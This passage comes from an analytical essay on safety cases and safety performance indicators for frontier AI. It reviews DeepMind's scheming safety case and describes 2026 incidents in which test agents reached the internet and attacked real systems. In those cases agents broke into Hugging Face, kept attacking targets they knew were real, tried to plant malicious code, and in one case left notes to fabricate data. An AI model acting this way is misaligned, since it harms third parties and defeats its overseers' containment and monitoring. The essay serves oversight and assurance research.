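The best reply from supporters of ability testing is that testers can leave a margin for error. They can train the model on the dangerous task, give it expert help and set the limit well below the level at which it could cause serious harm. Their conclusion may then hold even if they have somewhat underestimated the model's ability.

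Supporters of ODDs can answer that a limit on ability works only until a model exceeds it. A developer that still wants to release the model then has to justify the release by the model's users, tools and safeguards, which are the contents of an ODD. A limit on ability also doesn't help when the harm comes from too little ability, as with the skin cancer classifier.

The two approaches are compatible. Khlaaf recommends evaluating a model's capabilities before assessing its risks, because assessors cannot identify hazards without knowing what the system can do and how it fails. She would use benchmarks specific to the application. For the coding agent, a benchmark could measure how well the model finds ways out of containers. If the model is good at this, the developer needs much stronger evidence for the assumption that the container has no way out.

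## Safety cases for frontier AI and the indicators that would test them

A test of whether an agent can break out of its container covers one model with one set of tools, and the result can go out of date when either changes. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, December 2024) proposed detecting this by attaching safety performance indicators (SPIs), taken from UL 4600, to claims about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day.

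### Arguments that software can check

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposal. SPIs supply live measurements, and computer-readable "checkable safety arguments" link those measurements to claims. A management system then partly automates revisions to the safety case as the AI system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on a safety case template for cyber capabilities.

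For example, suppose a developer claims that its model breaks into a test network in fewer than 1% of attempts, even with expert help.

1. The developer runs 300 attempts, and all of them fail. This supports the claim at 95% confidence.
2. It stores the result with the model's version number and a list of the tools the model had.
3. It attaches an SPI to the claim, with the success rate as the metric and 1% as the threshold.
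4. A month later, engineers give the model a long-term memory. The software finds that the tool list no longer matches and marks the claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported.
5. The developer repeats the test, and the model succeeds in 12 of 300 attempts. At 4%, the SPI is violated, and the developer has to restrict the model or justify its release some other way, for instance by its safeguards.

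The software can detect old evidence and high numbers, but not whether the test network resembles a real one, so a badly designed test would continue to support the claim.

Lee and colleagues explain why AI needs this more than aircraft do. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but developers keep changing AI systems through further training, new data and new tools. A company that builds on somebody else's model may not control these changes or even hear about them. If a hospital's assistant runs on a rented model, a change to that model could therefore suddenly make a sound safety case outdated. Under UL 4600, the hospital would have to treat the rented model as part of the item and argue that it would learn of any change in time.

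### Work since 2024

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and used them to write reusable templates for safety cases, including a pattern for updating the case when a model changes. They illustrated the approach with a government system that evaluates tenders.

Engineers who work on autonomous systems have also tried to automate the updating of safety cases. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes several methods, including ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a safety case that a change affects so that engineers can decide which evidence to regenerate first. This would be useful for language models too, but one round of training can alter everything a model does, which makes it harder to identify the affected evidence.

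*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that learns from past runs how often an agent moves from one kind of situation to another. The monitor uses this to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold set by the user. In tests with household agents, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept about 80% of the usual task completion. A stricter setting that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

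ProbGuard is a safety monitor, not an SPI, because it acts on one run at a time and its threshold is not tied to a claim in a safety case. A developer could build an SPI from it by measuring how often it intervenes across all runs and comparing that rate with the rate assumed in the safety case.

No one seems to have published a trial of a dynamic safety case on a deployed frontier model yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes.

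### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case in 2025 for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
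- Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. If the premise about what a model needs is false, the test results don't rule out that harm, however good the tests were.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The work came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's and SaferAI. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. Each member first read the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the scope and logic, worked out how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote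 three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's confirmation bias.

The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. Ordinary controls failed in two software incidents where nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a coding error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

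The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to DeepMind's supporting claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they show that a model with access to important systems could do great damage by mistake, but they provide less evidence about whether a model could carry out a deliberate plan without stealth.

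The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that the model does poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, which is that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment.

### What the safety case left out

DeepMind did not define the system its claim covered. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and surrounding software. They drew their own diagram of a deployed system with 11 components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model. A model that seems unaware of its situation in a test might learn about it once deployed, from its instructions, stored notes or a web search.

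UL 4600 avoids this gap by requiring the safety case to cover the whole item. A test of the Waymo car alone, for example, might not have revealed the remote assistant's mistake about the school bus.

The operating environment was also unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. In UL 4600's terms, the case had no usable ODD. If the Google Maps team began to use the model, nobody could say whether this was an ODD exit. Nobody could estimate the exposure either, because it might differ by a factor of a hundred between the two readings.

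The case was almost as vague about when it would stop holding. DeepMind expected its conclusion to apply to the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. A robotaxi company would have the same problem if it parked its cars from December to March instead of checking for snow. The reviewers add that DeepMind had reasons to improve some of the relevant abilities during those four months, because planning and situational awareness make a model more useful.

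DeepMind also named no events that would make it reassess the case. The reviewers suggest reassessing it after model updates, sudden gains in ability, wider deployment and new information about threats. They also want developers to collect near misses and use them to update the risk assessment. In UL 4600, an SPI violation prompts reassessment. Without a trigger, a false claim can remain in the safety case until someone happens to reread it.

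A reassessment can start when a model fails in ways that existing tests did not capture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports such failures in a model built for long tasks, which staff were trying out. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. Ratiu and colleagues' meta-SPI covers much the same situation, in which losses occur without any warning from lower-level indicators.

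The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only a research exercise. They could not establish whether the company had used it to decide on a release, although the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites it. They also fault the case for departing from the format of their own framework, which Bloomfield helped to create. Those departures matter less than the missing system definition, which any reviewer would need. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the case and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

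DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review reports no comments from the company.

### Four candidate indicators

The reviewers ask developers for measurable limits but let them choose the numbers. The table below is the author's own attempt to set such limits for the coding agent in the previous section, assuming a company sells it widely and it runs 10 million times a year. The thresholds are invented.

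| Claim | Metric | Threshold | Exposure | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely exceeds its permissions | Runs with at least one unauthorised action | 1 in 10,000 | Agent runs | Tool logs, and a random sample of runs that people check |
| The monitor catches unauthorised actions | Share of planted violations that it misses | 5% | Planted violations | Exercises in which staff play the attacker |
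| Staff stop dangerous runs in time | Critical alerts that staff neither clear nor answer with a pause within 30 minutes | 1 in 100 | Critical alerts | Times of alerts, decisions and pauses |
| The agent cannot get out of its container | Successful escapes in tests | 0 in 300 | Attempts after each change of model or tools | Test records |

The metric for permissions is a violation rate, which *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines as an average over runs. The violations it lists include unsafe tool actions and data leaks.

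The monitor needs its own indicator because companies do not always check that their safeguards keep working. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company that uses an AI monitor to supervise its agents and keeps logs that nobody can edit. The company had not shown that it would notice if a safeguard fell below the required standard, and it appeared to assess how well its safeguards worked only when it drafted a periodic report.

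The 30 minutes come from a rule OpenAI announced in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

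Together the two steps could take an hour. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds would make 720 calls in that time. OpenAI's rule sets a deadline but is not yet an SPI, because it is not tied to a safety claim and does not limit how often staff may miss the deadline.

The escape test is what Herd and Heinemann call an event-driven SPI, which engineers update after a specific event such as a software release. No escapes in 300 attempts would support only the claim that the escape rate is below 1%, and a rate near 1% would be far too high for an agent that makes 10 million runs. The indicator could warn of a large change in the model's ability, but it could not support the word "cannot" in the claim.

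### Why one unauthorised run in 10,000 has no accepted basis

To justify the threshold for unauthorised actions, the company would have to work backwards from an acceptable amount of harm:

threshold = serious incidents accepted per year / (runs per year × chance that a violation causes a serious incident)

If the company accepts one serious incident a year and 1 violation in 1,000 causes one, the threshold is:

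1 / (10,000,000 × 0.001) = 1 in 10,000

The company can count its runs, but the other two numbers are guesses. If 1 violation in 100 causes a serious incident, the threshold should be 1 in 100,000 runs. If only 1 violation in 10,000 does, the threshold could be 1 in 1,000 runs. The threshold could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, even if everyone agreed to accept one serious incident a year.

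More data may not settle the chance of harm, because that chance depends on what the agent can access. Reading a file without permission may be harmless in a test folder but very serious in a payroll system. A more capable model may also do more damage with the same access, so an estimate based on last year's model may not apply to this year's.

Deciding how many incidents are acceptable takes value judgments as well as measurement. The designers of RSS could base their target on the fatality rate of human drivers, but nobody has agreed on a comparable starting point for AI agents.

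*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which proposes metrics for systems built from AI agents, describes the thresholds in its case studies as "example policy values, not empirical benchmark results". It leaves users to set their own thresholds based on the setting and how much risk they will tolerate. DeepMind also described thresholds in its safety case as "somewhat arbitrary", according to Barrett and colleagues.

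An arbitrary threshold can still be useful. If the rate of unauthorised actions triples after an update, engineers should investigate regardless of the threshold. But staying below an arbitrary threshold does not show that a company's agent is acceptably safe.

### Exposure, harm and a human baseline

A kilometre is an imperfect unit of exposure, since some roads are more dangerous than others, but it is the same length for every car. An agent run can take five steps or five thousand. Suppose an agent needs human intervention once every 2,000 steps on average. About 1% of its 20-step runs will need intervention. If customers start giving it 2,000-step tasks, the figure rises to 63%, although the agent is no worse at each step. *AI Agent Systems* therefore also gives a formula for interventions per step. But a step can be anything from reading a file to deleting a database, so the developer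 would have to report different types of action separately.

Companies also publish incidents without exposure data, such as the number of runs in which the incidents could have occurred. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, including a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI said the reports did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the six cases came from a thousand runs, which would be alarming, or from a billion, which might not be.

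AI has one advantage here, because runs accumulate quickly. At 10 million runs a year, the agent would complete the 30,000 clean runs that a claim of 1 in 10,000 requires in a little over a day. Waymo or Aurora would have to wait months or years for comparable evidence about serious crashes. The agent's runs would have to be independent, however, which is doubtful if thousands of copies meet the same fault at once.

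The developer must still recognise a violation when it happens. Crashes leave dents, injuries and insurance claims, but an agent's unauthorised action may look like ordinary work in a log. Monitors find some of these actions, but *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) warns that the quality of a monitor is limited by the signal it uses. Many monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported measurements suggesting that such reasoning was becoming less legible, which weakens the case for relying on it.

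A less effective monitor can make an SPI look better. Suppose the agent takes unauthorised actions in 1.5 of every 10,000 runs and the monitor catches 80% of them. The company records 1.2 per 10,000, which exceeds the threshold of 1. If the next model has the same true rate but the monitor catches only 40%, the company records 0.6 and meets the SPI. The table includes planted violations for this reason, although a monitor may catch them more easily than real ones.

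There is also less agreement about what counts as harm. DeepMind left it to society to set the threshold for "severe harm". Barrett and colleagues set it at more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and cite a New York law with a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. These events are so rare that they could serve only as lagging indicators. For everyday deployments, the developer would need to track smaller events, such as lost data or money, and have a common way to count them.

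Human baselines are scarce too. Few companies know, for example, how often their human programmers exceed their permissions, and DeepMind's baselines for its tests came from very few people and were noisy. Where an AI system replaces an existing process, a developer can argue that it is no worse than what it replaces, but Lee and colleagues point out that many of those processes never had formal certification.

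These problems are smaller in narrow uses. A hospital could count the drafts its AI assistant writes, have doctors define a dangerous error, and measure how often nurses make the same error without the assistant. It could then justify a threshold much as a car maker does. The problems are greatest for a general agent whose customers choose the tasks, and for catastrophes that have never happened.

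### Duties that already exist

Several laws and company commitments already call for monitoring or safety arguments. None of those described here clearly requires a developer to state both an operating domain and a threshold for how often something may go wrong in it.

The EU AI Act comes closest to UL 4600 on the operational design domain, because it requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to state an intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Article 72 also requires these providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, but it sets no numerical threshold. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

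Developers of general models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which concerns the most capable models, includes commitments to monitor models after release and to define measurable tiers of risk. These tiers are thresholds, but each developer chooses its own and usually defines them by what a model can do. A developer can use a capability tier to decide when to add safeguards, but the tier doesn't set a limit on how often those safeguards may fail.

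OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet EU and Californian rules. It covers models released to the public and, for some risks, models used only inside the company. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. DeepMind's safety case lacks re-evaluation triggers of this kind, though OpenAI's depend on somebody judging that the risk has increased.

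OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). This would extend the safety case to a stage before release, when a model may already have access to tools. The proposal is not a legal duty. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework, so outsiders have no settled threshold to check.

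Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and issue a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

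These summaries of the Illinois law mention neither a stated operating domain nor a threshold for measured failures, so an auditor checking compliance will depend heavily on what the developer wrote in its framework. A developer that commits only to "monitor for unauthorised actions" could pass the audit by running a monitor, whatever the monitor finds. If the developer instead commits to no more than 1 unauthorised run in 10,000, the auditor can ask for the logs, count the runs and test how many violations the monitor misses.

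## Test environments that were not closed: AI agent incidents of 2026

The coding agent's developer assumed that the agent could not get out of its container. AI companies make a similar assumption when they test whether a model can break into computer systems. They switch off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the safety of the test depends on the claim that the test environment keeps the model from affecting real systems. In 2026 this claim proved false at several organisations.

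### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release drove most of the activity. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other.

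Three outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Assuming there were at least 20,000, at most about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

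Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led OpenAI to its agents, and on 20 July it found evidence linking them to the attack. It announced the link the next day. The agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

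The assumption had already failed several weeks earlier. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet from environments that were meant to be closed, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run with the same problem, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again within about a day.

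### Anthropic's open connection and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm.

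Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Nobody had checked this written assumption, and both Claude and the engineers were relying on it.

These runs in effect left the operational design domain, and the three models handled this differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions about newer models from these three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

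Cases at Meta and Google also involved Irregular, though it is unclear whether they had the same cause. In Australia, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government was notified on 10 September.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, involved a different assumption. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, but did not anticipate that they would use it to target real people and organisations. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

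### Detection and disclosure

The delays in this table run from the first known failure in each case. The ranges for Anthropic are wide because it gives only the month, April, for its earliest incidents.

| Case | Assumption | Written down? | Who noticed first | Days to detection | Days to public disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, 26 May | Agents cannot reach the internet | As a setting; as a safety claim, unknown | OpenAI staff | About 0 | 71 | Runs continued |
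| Hugging Face, 11 July | Agents cannot reach the internet or each other | As a setting; as a safety claim, unknown | Hugging Face | 2 to 5 (OpenAI: 8) | 5 (OpenAI: 10) | OpenAI stopped the tests and later paused some training |
| Anthropic, April | Test machines have no internet access | Yes, in the model's instructions | Anthropic, in a review | 85 to 114 | 91 to 120 | Stopped all cyber tests |
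| AISI, 25 July | Agents will use the internet only as intended | Unknown | AISI's security team | 3 | 10 | Stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (government told after 84) | Unknown |

OpenAI's staff noticed the May problem almost immediately, but 54 days passed between the first internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Faster detection would not have helped much without a rule for how to respond.

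The table can include only failures that somebody found. Two of the three organisations affected by Anthropic's tests had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Without the review that OpenAI's incident prompted, these cases might still be unknown.

### Indicators that could have given an earlier warning

A simple SPI for OpenAI would have been the number of runs in which an agent reached an outside address from an environment meant to be closed. With a threshold of zero, OpenAI would have exceeded it by 26 May, 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had observed this, but nothing tied the observation to a safety claim that somebody then had to withdraw or defend.

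OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, because OpenAI made it after studying the breach.

Anthropic could have used a simpler indicator. Before each test, software on the test machine could try to reach a known outside address and record the result. This check can reveal an open connection before any agent uses it. It would probably have missed OpenAI's problem, because those machines had no direct internet access, and it would not have helped AISI, which already knew about its connection. AISI needed to monitor what its agents did with the connection, and it is now starting to do so.

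Impossible tasks may be a more general warning sign. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. At Anthropic, agents in two of the three incidents turned to real systems after having trouble reaching their simulated target. At AISI, a mistake in the instructions for some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also broke the rules in runs without this mistake.

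A developer could track the share of test runs that use tasks with no confirmed solution, and monitor those runs more closely. Removing all such tasks would make the tests less useful, since a test of only solved tasks may not show how much a new model has improved.

In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its other leading indicators, the audits before release, had not warned it of misalignment this severe. That failure would trigger the first of Ratiu and colleagues' meta-SPIs. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour the audits missed, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

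### Six runs, three incidents or one misunderstanding

Anthropic's failures can be counted as six runs that reached real systems, three incidents, or the one misunderstanding with a contractor that preceded them. For estimating how often such misunderstandings occur, the count is one, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number. Six independent failures would give an interval of 2.2 to 13.1, which is much narrower relative to the estimate. The same counting problem arises when seven Waymos drive into the same roadworks on the same night.

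A contractor that works for several companies can also make their failures coincide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three companies has a 2% chance per year of leaving a test environment open. If each builds its own and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 1 in 125,000. If all three rent from one contractor that has a 2% chance per year of making a mistake that affects every client, the chance is 1 in 50. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

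If the Meta and Google cases had the same cause as Anthropic's, they are mainly evidence about one contractor's arrangements and provide little information about how often other test environments are open. They would still matter, because one mistake would have affected three of the leading AI companies.

Sharing a contractor also has a benefit, because the contractor can fix a fault for every client at once. Under UL 4600, the contractor's environment would count as part of the item, so each client would have to argue that the environment was closed and could not rely on the contractor's assurance alone.

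METR staff investigated OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic and AISI both plan to work with METR on theirs. If METR's methods miss a kind of problem, all three outside reviews may miss it too.

### Ten runs in 122

AISI's incident is unusual because the number of test runs is known. The institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

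The institute's figures give these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on AISI's mix of models. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been much higher.

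The intervals are valid only if the runs were independent, and they were not. AISI reports that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and that later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. If this dependence doubled the variance, the interval for all models would widen to about 3% to 18%. The 19 actions are even less independent than the 10 runs, so runs are the better basis for a rate.

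It would be a mistake to conclude that 8% of Mythos 5's or GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary runs go wrong in this way. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, allowed open internet access and set a task that involved attacking a system. The rate in ordinary use is an average over the conditions of ordinary use:

deployment rate = (share of runs under AISI's conditions × 8.2%) + (share under other conditions × unknown rate)

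AISI notes that the model configurations it tested are not commercially available, so the first share is close to zero. The result then depends almost entirely on the unknown rate, which more runs of the same test would not help to estimate.

OpenAI has some evidence that the difference is large. In preliminary experiments after its incident, running a model with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Those experiments used a different test from AISI's, and there is no good reason to expect the same factor for Mythos 5 on AISI's challenge. If AISI's rate did fall by a factor of 100, it would be about 1 run in 1,200.

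AISI's rate is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. If the runs were independent and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would occur about 2% of the time. AISI could also repeat the challenge in a closed environment with each new model and treat a rising rate as a warning.

### The companies' accounts and their critics

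OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because agents at Anthropic and AISI also targeted real systems during difficult tests with some safeguards off, and those conditions are common in cyber testing.

Critics have focused on OpenAI's response to the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance and finds that OpenAI's report does not settle which standards the industry should adopt. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. According to Axios'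 *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told there was no internet access. Its later admission about severe misalignment attributes more of what happened to the models' behaviour. Both explanations can be right, since the open connection made the incidents possible, but one model stopped when it recognised a real target and another did not.

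Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and read transcripts that were almost all from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the May events, OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for their experiments.

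A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has. The comparison is reasonable, since the NTSB's report on the Uber crash covered the company's safety decisions as well as the car's behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants more access, including interviews with staff, complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues still consider OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. A company that expects harsh treatment may be less willing to invite reviewers.

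### Pausing tests and parking a fleet

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down all known work with the model family responsible, but it then found one more version in use and shut that down on 29 July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the wider pause in August. Some training, including the largest planned reinforcement learning runs, was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause, while smaller runs and customer products continued.

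Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most had restarted by the end of August, but some still needed manual review or better monitoring. In-house tests had resumed too, though Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that Anthropic gave no date for resuming tests by outside firms. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that those firms will face new rules.

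These pauses resemble Waymo's withdrawal from freeways. Both AI companies restricted activity in the conditions where the assumption had failed and left their other services running. This was reasonable because the incidents involved models without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

Stopping an AI agent ends an incident less completely than parking a self-driving taxi does. OpenAI's staff had to delete administrator accounts that agents had created, and Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials. AISI and GitHub removed material that agents had left on GitHub's software platform.

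Pausing tests also creates a safety risk. Companies use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so if training continues during the pause, they may end up with a more capable model that they understand less well. Waymo could gather evidence during its suspension by driving with specialists behind the wheel. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is to test smaller or better-understood models in a more isolated environment, and OpenAI did continue smaller-scale tests.

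Restarting safely is the hardest part. OpenAI's cyber tests resumed on 7 July after a break of about two days, and the same assumption failed again almost immediately. Waymo's freeway fix lasted 133 days before the next known failure. The AI failure came sooner partly because so many agents were running. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would find it is 18%. Agents that can communicate may then share the method.

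Before restarting, a company can have its own testers try to break out of the test environment, then repeat the attempt after every change. OpenAI now plans to automate such tests, because changes to a system can invalidate an earlier security guarantee.

California's DMV decides when Waymo has done enough to return to the state's freeways, but OpenAI and Anthropic set their own conditions for restarting and judged themselves whether they had met them. OpenAI had a strong incentive to restart soon, because the pause delayed its research and, it says, the new safeguards came at "great cost".
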